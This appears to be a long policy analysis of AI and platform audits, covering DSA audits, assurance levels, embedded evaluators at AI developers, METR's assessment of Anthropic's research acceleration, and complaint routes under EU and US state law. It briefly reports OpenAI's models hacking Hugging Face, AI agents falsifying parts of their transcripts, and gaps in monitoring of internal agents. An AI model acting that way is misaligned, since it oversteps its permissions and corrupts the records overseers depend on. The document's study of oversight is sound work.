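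The first 19 companies published their audits at the end of 2024. Most had hired one of the Big Four accounting firms, according to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025). Among the eight social media platforms, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting, which is not a Big Four firm.

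#### What the auditors concluded

Compact (2026) reports that every first-round audit except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. In the second round, published in late 2025, 19 platforms received a negative opinion, Snapchat passed with comments, and only the adult site Stripchat passed outright.

However, a platform can fail overall because of very few obligations. KPMG (2026) counted the auditors' opinions on individual obligations and found that most were positive:

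| Opinion on an obligation | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG describes this as steady improvement. It may be right, but KPMG is one of the auditors, and the numbers would look the same if auditors had become more lenient. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without re-checks like those used in Gujarat.

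Audit results were unusually favourable for Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which set the duties most like those of an AI developer. First-round opinions on these articles were mostly positive, and only X received any negative ones, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025). The auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process, linked each risk to a countermeasure, and had paperwork that broadly matched the law. They declined to give an opinion on four platforms that the European Commission was investigating.

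#### Whose definition of compliance

Holznagel's most important criticism concerns the audit criteria, the standard against which an auditor measures compliance. The DSA uses many words that need interpretation, such as "promptly" and "frequently". In its audit of Facebook, EY copied the text of the law as its criteria and, where available, added "management's definition" of the unclear terms. Its contract with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

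The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal content. Facebook defines "frequently" as at least seven violations in a year, and its policy is to block these users for 24 hours in the country concerned. An auditor who accepts this definition can check whether Facebook blocks people after the seventh violation, but will not notice that the threshold may be far too high. Meta's auditor, EY, has then certified only that Meta meets its own definition of compliance.

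The auditors' caution is understandable, because accountants are not judges and two firms that interpreted the law for themselves might reach different conclusions about identical conduct. The Commission's detailed rules for these audits are also ambiguous, because they tell auditors to define their criteria using information that includes the platform's own benchmarks. In EurLexa's copy, the rules even allow an auditor to add remarks about a platform's benchmark and still conclude that the platform complied.

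Holznagel replies that Article 37 requires an audit of compliance with the DSA, not with the platform's reading of it. He accepts that this would make audits more subjective but thinks several competing interpretations would help clarify what the law means. His argument is persuasive for the DSA because a court can settle what that law means, regardless of how the platform reads it. It would help less in Illinois, where the auditor mostly checks whether a developer has followed its own document.

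As a side effect, the audits made many of the platforms' internal definitions public for the first time, so regulators and campaigners can now challenge the seven-violation rule.

#### What the auditors left out

In its audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions that the Commission was investigating, including the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. EY reasoned that the Commission might have evidence that EY had not seen. Holznagel finds no basis in the DSA for withholding conclusions for this reason, and EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. The practice leaves gaps where a second opinion would be most useful. FTI Consulting audited X's risk assessment despite a similar investigation, and reported that it had seen no evidence of "robust and effective" assessments.

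Testing was also limited. EY checked, for example, that Facebook sent a confirmation after someone reported illegal content, but Holznagel found no sign that auditors had sent large numbers of reports to see how platforms responded. EY's audit of YouTube gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of its algorithms, including those that recommend videos. EY explained that algorithms may not work as intended, but that risk is a reason to examine them more closely.

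FTI's audit of X suggests that auditors can do more under the same rules. For example, FTI measured how readable X's terms were and explained its method. But one audit is weak evidence that a different kind of auditor would do better, because X may have broken more rules than other platforms.

### The Facebook privacy assessments

Facebook had already gone through outside assessments in the United States. In 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against the company over its privacy promises. The settlement required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have it independently assessed every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC for the assessments, with the FTC's approval.

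The assessor had to explain why Facebook's privacy controls were appropriate to its size and the sensitivity of its data, and to certify that they worked well enough to give reasonable assurance of protection. As written, these requirements went beyond checking whether Facebook did what it said.

In its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that the controls were working effectively. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data through a personality quiz. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people could be affected. In 2019, the FTC accused the company of violating the 2012 order, and Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty.

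Most of that data had left Facebook before PwC's assessment period began, and no assessor can promise that nothing will go wrong. PwC may also have followed the usual method for such assessments, in which case the method was the problem. The FTC seems to have thought the method was inadequate. Its new order requires assessors to gather, sample and test evidence themselves, bars them from relying primarily on what managers tell them, and lets the FTC remove an assessor.

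The FTC had approved the assessor in advance and asked about more than compliance, but the assessments still failed to alert it. Illinois requires neither advance approval nor questions beyond compliance. It does require developers to publish the redacted report, so outside experts will be able to criticise a weak audit much sooner.

### Choosing and paying auditors differently

The United States has already tried supervising financial auditors without changing who pays them. After several accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

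Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want a similar board for AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, use standard contracts so that developers cannot shop for a favourable audit, and wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Some co-authors work for organisations that test AI models and could gain from a larger audit market.

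Illinois could move towards the Gujarat system by amending SB 315, which already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the act. The state could use such a fee to pay auditors that it selects itself, and spend some of the money on re-checks. It would need officials who can recognise a competent auditor, and it might choose badly, but it would not lose business if the audit found problems.

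### AI assurance levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion even if one auditor spent a week reading documents and the other spent months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company.

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring prevents its models from sabotaging the company's software. The levels might work as follows.

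**AAL-1** is the best that current practice offers. The auditor could test the monitoring of one model and report how it performed, but would rely heavily on the company for information, such as whether staff use the tested version.

AAL-2 requires the auditor to have more access to non-public information and to rely less on the company's statements. The auditor could read internal records and interview staff to find out whether some teams run the model without monitoring. The auditor's conclusion would cover the company's practices as well as one system.

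**AAL-3** would go further in both respects. The auditor would accept fewer assumptions and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.

**AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out significant deception, such as the company running a more dangerous model on computers it had not disclosed. The auditor might need records of how the company uses all its computing power.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models. They say the two highest levels are not yet feasible and need research. For now, then, even a very good audit cannot rule out that a developer is deliberately misleading the auditor.

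SB 315 does not set an assurance level. The auditor may see all the materials it reasonably needs, which could support something like AAL-2, but a developer could also hire an auditor that asks for little. The auditor must describe its methods and the information it reviewed, so an expert reader could at least estimate the level afterwards.

An auditor could establish beyond doubt that a developer followed a framework with reckless thresholds, because a high level of assurance does not broaden an audit's scope. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess developers against industry best practice and the law as well as company policy, and to choose their own criteria instead of accepting the company's.

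### The objections to mandatory audits

#### Cost

An audit costs more than the auditor's fee. Homewood and colleagues point out that employees have to give interviews, lawyers have to check what the company discloses, and managers have to negotiate the terms. Some of these costs are the same for a small company as for a large one, which would be a serious objection to auditing every AI start-up. The Illinois audit duty avoids this problem by covering only large developers.

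Audits also create security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. If an auditor takes away notes on how a developer protects its model weights, those notes could help someone steal the weights. This risk justifies rules such as on-site review, although a developer could use them to slow down an unwelcome auditor.

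The audited company also benefits. Employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not reported to their managers. An audit can also show competitors that a developer is keeping its promises, which matters for companies such as OpenAI, whose safeguards may depend on what competitors do.

#### Scarce expertise

Few organisations combine experience of auditing with knowledge of frontier models. The Big Four know how to sample evidence and document a conclusion, but the DSA audits suggest they may avoid difficult technical judgements. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research understand the models, but they are smaller and may depend on developers for access. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two, which SB 315 allows by letting auditors contract the experts they need.

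Auditors in Illinois have until 2028 to prepare, two years less than California's draft allowed. The act covers only a handful of companies, so few audits will be needed and the lack of auditors may be manageable. The shortage could still make conflicts of interest worse. If only three or four firms can do the work, most will probably have advised the companies they audit or tested their models, and the act is unclear about whether that disqualifies them.

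*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. A trial would help a company find and fix problems early, but it would also show the company which auditors are easy to satisfy.

#### False reassurance

An inaccurate or narrow audit can do more harm than no audit if it makes customers and officials less vigilant. PwC's assessments gave the FTC reason to believe that someone was watching Facebook's privacy controls. An AI developer with a weak framework could likewise advertise that an independent auditor had found it in substantial compliance with Illinois law. Few readers would realise that the auditor had not judged whether the safeguards were adequate.

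This is a strong reason to make auditors state prominently what they did not examine and identify commitments too vague to check. It is a weaker reason to do without audits, because developers already describe themselves as compliant, and without an audit nobody outside the company has compared that description with its records.

Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as a company changes its models and the software around them. They want each conclusion to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. Illinois requires a new audit only once a year, however many models a developer releases in between. A developer that replaced its monitoring a month after the audit could keep the signed report on its website until the next audit, although a misleading claim that it still complied could violate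 the act.

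## Access to internal systems, staff and records

An auditor that sees only what a developer publishes can rarely tell whether the developer kept its promises. Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels that rise partly with how much non-public information the auditor gets. Some laws let officials demand such information, but so far outsiders seem to have learned the most about how developers use their own models when the developers voluntarily gave them access.

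### What each kind of access can establish

The table lists five kinds of access and, for each, a promise that an outsider could not check with less access. The first four promises come from real companies' policies, and the last is invented.

| Access | Promise | Why less would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | OpenAI will announce it publicly if it lowers its safeguards because of a competitor | Only the public record shows whether it made an announcement |
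| Queries to the model | xAI will not deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a particular honesty test | Public documents contain only the company's own score |
| Internal documents | OpenAI will explain in a Safeguards Report why its protections are sufficient before it deploys a High model | A model's answers do not reveal what staff wrote or when they approved it |
| Interviews | Anthropic will delay development if its leaders believe that it leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | Leaders may not write down what they believe |
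| Live systems | A developer will monitor everything its AI agents do inside the company | Documents and staff can describe only how they think the monitoring works |

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal activity. White-box access includes the model's weights, design and training data. The internal probes that Seth and Sankarapu recommend need more than black-box access. But even white-box access reveals little about how a company uses its model, such as whether some teams run it without monitoring.

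Internal documents can show when a company tested a model, who approved its release and whether the tests were demanding. Employees also know about habits and gaps that nobody has recorded, so an evaluator can learn a lot by comparing their accounts with the documents. However, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that staff may censor themselves when an outsider is present, or move sensitive discussions elsewhere.

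With access to live systems, an evaluator can test a safeguard instead of interviewing staff about it, and can find gaps that staff don't know exist. METR found a gap in Anthropic's monitoring this way, and called it "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

### What regulators can demand

| Regime | Documents | Models and other systems | Staff and premises |
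|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The Commission can demand documents and other information | It can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and can request source code | Neither article mentions interviews or inspections |
| Digital Markets Act | The Commission can demand documents and other information | It can demand access to data and algorithms, with explanations | It can inspect premises, question staff there, and interview anyone who consents |
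| California | Officials receive risk summaries and incident reports, and the attorney general can subpoena records | SB 53 gives officials no power to test a model | The attorney general can subpoena testimony |
| Illinois | Officials receive risk summaries, incident reports and a redacted audit report | SB 315 gives access to the developer's auditor, not to officials | The auditor may have to work on the developer's premises |

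Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model if the documents it obtained are not enough to judge compliance. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. A developer that refuses access or supplies false information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can enter Google's offices to check how Google ranks hotels, but Articles 91 and 92 don't let it enter them to check how Google monitors its AI agents. It could demand the monitoring records and test the model. It is less clear whether it could test the monitoring system in operation, because Article 92 concerns access to the model.

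The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. Neither article requires it to announce a request or an evaluation, so the public may not know whether it has used the powers.

California's attorney general relies on the state's general investigation law to issue subpoenas, and subpoenaed OpenAI only after the Hugging Face hack. Data protection authorities can inspect an AI developer's premises, but only to check its use of personal data. In the United States, the proposed SAFE AI Act would give the government the most access, by placing its evaluators inside AI companies.

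#### Compulsory and voluntary access

A company can refuse access, choose who gets it, or wait until it expects a good result when access is voluntary, but not when it receives a lawful demand. Charnock and colleagues expect some developers to invite evaluators mainly when they think the findings will be favourable.

Voluntary access can still go deeper. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. Officials who rely on written demands need to know what to ask for. If some of a company's AI agents run without monitoring, for example, a complete and truthful reply to a demand for all monitoring records will contain nothing about those agents.

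### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Other industries have long had something similar. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not slaughter animals for human food without a federal inspector present. Those inspectors work for the government and have a legal right to be there, whereas the evaluators who have worked inside AI companies so far were there by invitation.

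#### Anthropic in March 2026

One METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the systems that monitor and restrict Anthropic's internal AI agents. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave the tester substantial access and made staff available for questions. The tester found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic fixed some of them, including a gap in coverage that it closed within 24 hours.

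METR (2026) at first limited who could see the full results. It gave Anthropic a 26-page report and let some of its own staff see a redacted version, then published more detail in May. The exercise was also narrow. METR's public account does not mention any check of whether someone at Anthropic reviews the monitoring system's alerts in time to prevent harm. Nor does it describe a procedure in case Anthropic refused to fix a serious problem.

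#### OpenAI in July and August 2026

After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits to resolve questions and correct weaknesses in earlier drafts. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, using AI-assisted analysis that cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

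The evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The evaluators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and found that agents had falsified parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts the evaluators reviewed. An investigator who trusted the transcripts could therefore have been misled even if everyone at OpenAI was honest.

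OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of its agents' traffic. But Charnock and colleagues note that it was not running its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on the cybersecurity tests that led to the hack. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

#### Terms for a lasting arrangement

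Charnock and colleagues set out what developers and evaluators should agree on before an assessment starts. The table compares their main recommendations with the engagement at Anthropic in March and the Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI.

| Term | What happened | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Each company agreed to access for one task | Evaluators get the same access as staff who do similar work, and the developer must give a specific reason for refusing a request |
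| Duration | Three weeks at Anthropic, six days at OpenAI | Continuous, with targeted investigations after serious incidents |
| Publication | Evaluators published findings after each engagement | Evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months, and the developer publishes its response |
| Redaction | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work | The developer can redact sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
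| Escalation | METR described no formal procedure at Anthropic | Findings go to a named senior employee, and serious or unresolved ones to the board |

The case for continuous access is that AI companies constantly change their internal systems. An evaluator who leaves after three weeks cannot tell whether a repaired safeguard still works after the next update. But evaluators who stay for years may become friendly with the people they assess, so Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who work elsewhere periodically review the evaluators' findings.

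Escalation would matter most when a company disagrees with a finding. At Anthropic, the named employee would probably be Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer. Someone in that position could act quickly on a serious finding but would also have reasons to play it down, so the evaluators need a way to take findings to the board. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a government body as a last resort, but they admit that developers may not accept this while assessments are voluntary.

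They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication, provided the public still learned that an assessment had taken place. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would let the company suppress the results the public most needs to see.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, and Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

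### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to be careful about who gets access. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, list seven risks. Someone could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it or bypass its safeguards. An evaluator could also expose information by accident, have login details stolen, or keep access after the work ends.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available AI models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a small organisation that holds several competing developers' secrets is likely to attract more attempts.

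These risks are partly an argument for embedded assessments. If evaluators work in the developer's offices on its computers, they do not have to send login details or files over the internet. The drawback is that they may overhear conversations or see plans that have nothing to do with their work. Charnock and colleagues and the RUSI paper offer safeguards for most of these problems:

| Concern | Safeguard |
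|---|---|
| Attackers use an evaluator's account | Company-managed computers, activity logs and a way to revoke access quickly |
| An evaluator sees unrelated secrets | Access only to what the task requires, and a separate workspace |
| An evaluator takes files away | Limits on copies, and checks on material before it leaves |
| An evaluator joins a competitor | A confidentiality agreement and a waiting period before changing jobs |
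| Access outlasts the assessment | Permissions that expire on a fixed date |

An evaluator bound by a waiting period might be less of a risk than the developer's own engineers, some of whom can move directly to a competitor. But a developer could also use these controls to obstruct an assessment. If managers read the evaluators' notes, for example, they learn what the evaluators suspect and whom they have spoken to. RUSI's principle of proportionality is useful because it ties each restriction to the risk that a particular kind of access creates. An evaluator who only reads monitoring records does not need access to the model's weights and should not have to accept restrictions meant to protect them.

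Legal risk is harder to manage. A developer may fear that a court will order it to hand over an evaluator's findings, as a US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A competitor that admits no evaluators has no such findings to hand over. Evaluators can promise to warn the developer of a court demand and to ask the court to keep the material confidential, but only requiring every large developer to admit evaluators would remove the advantage of refusing.

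None of these measures settles what the public may read afterwards, which became the main issue in METR's work on Anthropic's research.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI development, because new models could then arrive faster than people can assess them. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up.

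Outsiders cannot measure this from product launches, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. METR first approached the question mostly through documents. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on internal tests and a staff survey but only summarised the results, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. METR could identify the weak argument from the documents, but it needed the company's data to make its own estimate.

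#### The August report

In the public version of its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also received the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

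METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, so "not yet 2" was literally true for that indicator. But nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Another METR team reviewed a different section of the same report with much less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not ask for any redactions.

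#### What METR found with more access

METR's assessment of the acceleration in Anthropic's AI development ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held around 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR does not accept payment for such work, although developers let it use their models for free. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but gave more access than METR had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

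METR compared the recent pace of improvement on well-specified tasks with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis | Speed relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
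| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. Interviews and polls alone could not have produced these estimates. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Even if they were right, research may not have sped up as much, because an experiment that takes minutes to write may still wait days for computing power and then fail.

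The team also returned to the August report in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The team agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the report had understated the acceleration and that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold by then.

METR published both documents on 5 November. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it observed from current ones.

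METR's work may have prompted the announcement, but the timing does not prove it. US securities law makes companies liable for misleading statements in such filings, so Anthropic had another reason to be careful. Because the company relied on its expectations, it did not have to accept METR's view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July. The clearest effect of METR's access was that the public learned how much less certain Anthropic had been in private.

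#### What readers still cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly where the gaps are but cannot judge whether the missing evidence supports an estimate of 2 rather than 1.3. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

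Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the material was commercially sensitive. His argument has some force on safety grounds too, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could worsen the danger the threshold is meant to address. But it also means that the best evidence about acceleration will often be the evidence a company is least willing to publish. Anthropic had already encountered this problem when it attributed an earlier jump in capability to human researchers. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* records that Anthropic called its interviews with them its most direct evidence and the part it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

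In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that trusted evaluators cannot substitute for public evidence. A financial auditor can work in private because accountants broadly agree on how to check a company's books. Cotra points out that no such agreement exists on how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. If other researchers cannot see the evidence, they cannot find mistakes in the methods or develop better ones.

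More people could see some of the redacted evidence without it becoming public. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice already send the AI Office generally unredacted reports, and California keeps its summaries of internal risks out of public records. Either government could ask for the evidence behind METR's estimate, though it would need staff who could interpret it. A second evaluator could also examine the same records without seeing METR's answer first. Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. If one of them estimated 1.3 instead of 2, readers would know that the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

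## Challenges from competitors, users, campaigners and employees

An evaluator who works inside a company looks for problems whether or not anyone has complained. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called this "police patrol" oversight in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), an article about how the US Congress supervises government agencies. In this kind of oversight, the supervisor examines a sample of activities for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, the supervisor sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups spot violations, report them and seek a remedy.

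McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators had good reasons to prefer fire alarms, which rely on complaints, to police patrols. They were answering critics who thought Congress neglected oversight because it did little patrolling. In their account, patrols cover only a small sample of conduct, much of which bothers nobody. Complainants search for violations at their own expense and report what hurts them. Complaints also help when a law is vague, because a specific dispute prompts legislators to spell out what they meant.

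Regulators can also check companies through "fire alarms", meaning complaints from outsiders, but these need published criteria, someone who notices the harm, a way to complain and an authority that has to respond. For example, if a gatekeeper promises to answer app developers' requests within 30 days, it must publish that promise, and a developer who notices on day 31 that it has no answer must be able to report this to an authority that has to respond. The DMA, the GDPR and the state AI laws each lack at least one of these conditions for some of the conduct they cover.

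### Complaints under the Digital Markets Act

After the gatekeepers publish their yearly compliance reports, the Commission holds public workshops where competitors, customers and campaigners can question them. Küsters, in *Making Enforcement Negotiable?*, counted the Commission's DMA documents and found that records of stakeholder workshops fell from 12 to 4 after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Formal enforcement decisions fell by 37%, although overall activity rose by 18%. Küsters sees a retreat from proactive enforcement, which may be right, but the Commission had also held several preparatory workshops before the obligations first applied, which it did not need to repeat.

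Anyone can also report a gatekeeper's conduct to the Commission or a national authority under Article 27, but the authorities have full discretion over what to do and no obligation to follow up. Competitors who responded to the Commission's consultation on the Act complained of slow processes, a lack of transparency and delaying tactics by gatekeepers, according to Agence Europe's *Direct competitors of digital giants criticise European Commission's poor implementation of DMA* (2026).

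A company that gets no help from the European Commission can sue the gatekeeper in a national court, because the DMA's obligations apply directly. In August 2025, a court in Mainz, Germany, ruled for the email provider 1&1 Mail & Media in a dispute over how Google steered new Android users towards Gmail. Consumer organisations can also bring representative actions on behalf of many people. The Commission considers private enforcement "still at an early stage".

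Complainants can also challenge the Commission's own decisions in the EU courts, but may lose. Microsoft's browser, Edge, met the numerical thresholds for designation under the DMA, but the Commission exempted it in 2024. Opera, which makes a competing browser, challenged the exemption, but the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2026, according to Browser Choice Alliance's *EU court ruling preserves status quo*. The alliance, a coalition of browser developers, had wanted Edge designated so that European Windows users would get a browser choice screen.

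#### A success on Android

Android phones in the EU already have a screen where users choose a browser. But a user who chose Firefox, for example, could still find Chrome in the "hotseat", the row of icons that stays at the bottom of the home screen. In its 2026 compliance report, Google agreed to put the user's chosen browser there instead.

Wolters Kluwer attributes the change to pressure from outsiders, most prominently Open Web Advocacy, which campaigns for browser competition. Google was also in talks with the Commission, so nobody can say exactly how much the campaign contributed. Conditions for a fire alarm were close to ideal, because anyone with a phone could see the icon, a screenshot was enough to prove the complaint, and Google could fix the problem cheaply.

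Even so, Google promised the change only on new phones from its own brand, Pixel. Most Android users in Europe have phones from other manufacturers, such as Samsung, and people who already own a Pixel will not benefit either.

#### BEUC's "cosmetic compliance" report

In November 2026, the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), which represents national consumer groups, summarised a year of evidence that it had submitted to the Commission. BEUC's *Cosmetic compliance* (2026) concludes that the gatekeepers "still likely breach the DMA far too often". It says most of them frequently use biased screens and behavioural techniques to discourage people from choosing alternatives. It also accuses several of them of stalling on the obligations that most affect their business models:

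- Meta on consent to use personal data
- Apple on steering, interoperability and alternative app distribution
- Alphabet on consent, self-preferencing, steering, app distribution and default choices
- Amazon on price controls

BEUC is an advocacy group, and its list consists of suspected breaches. The EU, whose executive enforces the DMA, co-funds BEUC, according to the group's *European Commission is right to prevent Google's anti-steering and self-preferencing practices* (2026). But BEUC's *First bloom* also credits the DMA with benefits such as contactless payments on iPhones without Apple Pay. The Commission had also found breaches by Meta on consent, by Apple on steering and, in its search decision, by Google on self-preferencing, but it had made no such finding on the DMA accusation against Amazon.

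The companies' public answers are about the law in general and predate BEUC's report. In July 2026, after Apple lost a court case over its gatekeeper designation, a spokesperson said that the DMA went beyond what was lawful and proportionate and left users vulnerable to new risks (B.T.'s *Apple taber EU-sag om digital konkurrence* (2026)). Meta had accused the Commission of making demands outside the scope of the DMA, according to Agence Europe's *Meta and Apple criticise European Commission's approach* (2025). Google similarly complains about having to remove features that people like.

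Apple's argument matters for BEUC's point about biased screens because a warning that puts people off a rival app store might be a trick, or it might protect them from malicious software. A regulator could compare the warning with those the gatekeeper shows for its own apps, and test how each affects people's choices. The Commission accepts that gatekeepers' design choices can create unnecessary friction, and plans to use behavioural evidence where necessary.

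The dispute over Meta's consent screens shows that a complainant may have to persist for more than a year. In January 2025, BEUC told the authorities that Meta presented its option for less personalised ads too late in the process and described it in unclear, biased language (BEUC, 2026). Three months later, the Commission found that an older version of the screens breached the DMA, but it did not yet rule on the version BEUC had complained about. Under threat of periodic penalty payments, Meta made minor changes in June 2025 and larger ones in January 2026. BEUC then had to start again by analysing the new screens.

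### Complaints under the GDPR

The GDPR gives complainants stronger rights. Under Article 77, anyone who believes a firm has unlawfully used their personal data can complain to a data protection authority. The authority must investigate as far as appropriate and tell the complainant the outcome. If it does not handle the complaint, or does not update the complainant within three months, the complainant can take it to court under Article 78.

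People can also sue the firm under Article 79 without waiting for the authority to act. Article 80 lets them ask a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them, and member states may also allow these organisations to act without such a request. This is useful because few people would spend years in court over one firm's use of their data, but a group such as noyb can specialise in such cases.

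The EU's Court of Justice has strengthened the authorities' duty to respond. In December 2023, in cases involving the German credit agency Schufa, it held that national courts must fully review an authority's decision on a complaint. But in September 2024, it held that an authority need not impose a fine or take any other corrective measure if none is necessary, for instance because the firm has already dealt with the problem.

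An authority may still take years to decide, especially when a complaint from one country concerns a firm based in another. An EU regulation adopted in 2025 sets a general limit of 15 months for such cross-border investigations and will apply from April 2027.

These rights also depend on someone noticing the problem, which Facebook users cannot do if Meta trains on their posts despite an objection.

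### Complaints under the state AI laws

Outsiders have far fewer rights under the state AI laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must give both developers and the public a way to report critical safety incidents. Under section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, the office must review developers' reports, but it may choose whether to review the public's.

SB 53 creates no formal procedure for someone who thinks a developer has ignored its safety framework. That person can try to interest the attorney general or the press, as the Midas Project did with its allegation against OpenAI, but has no right to a decision.

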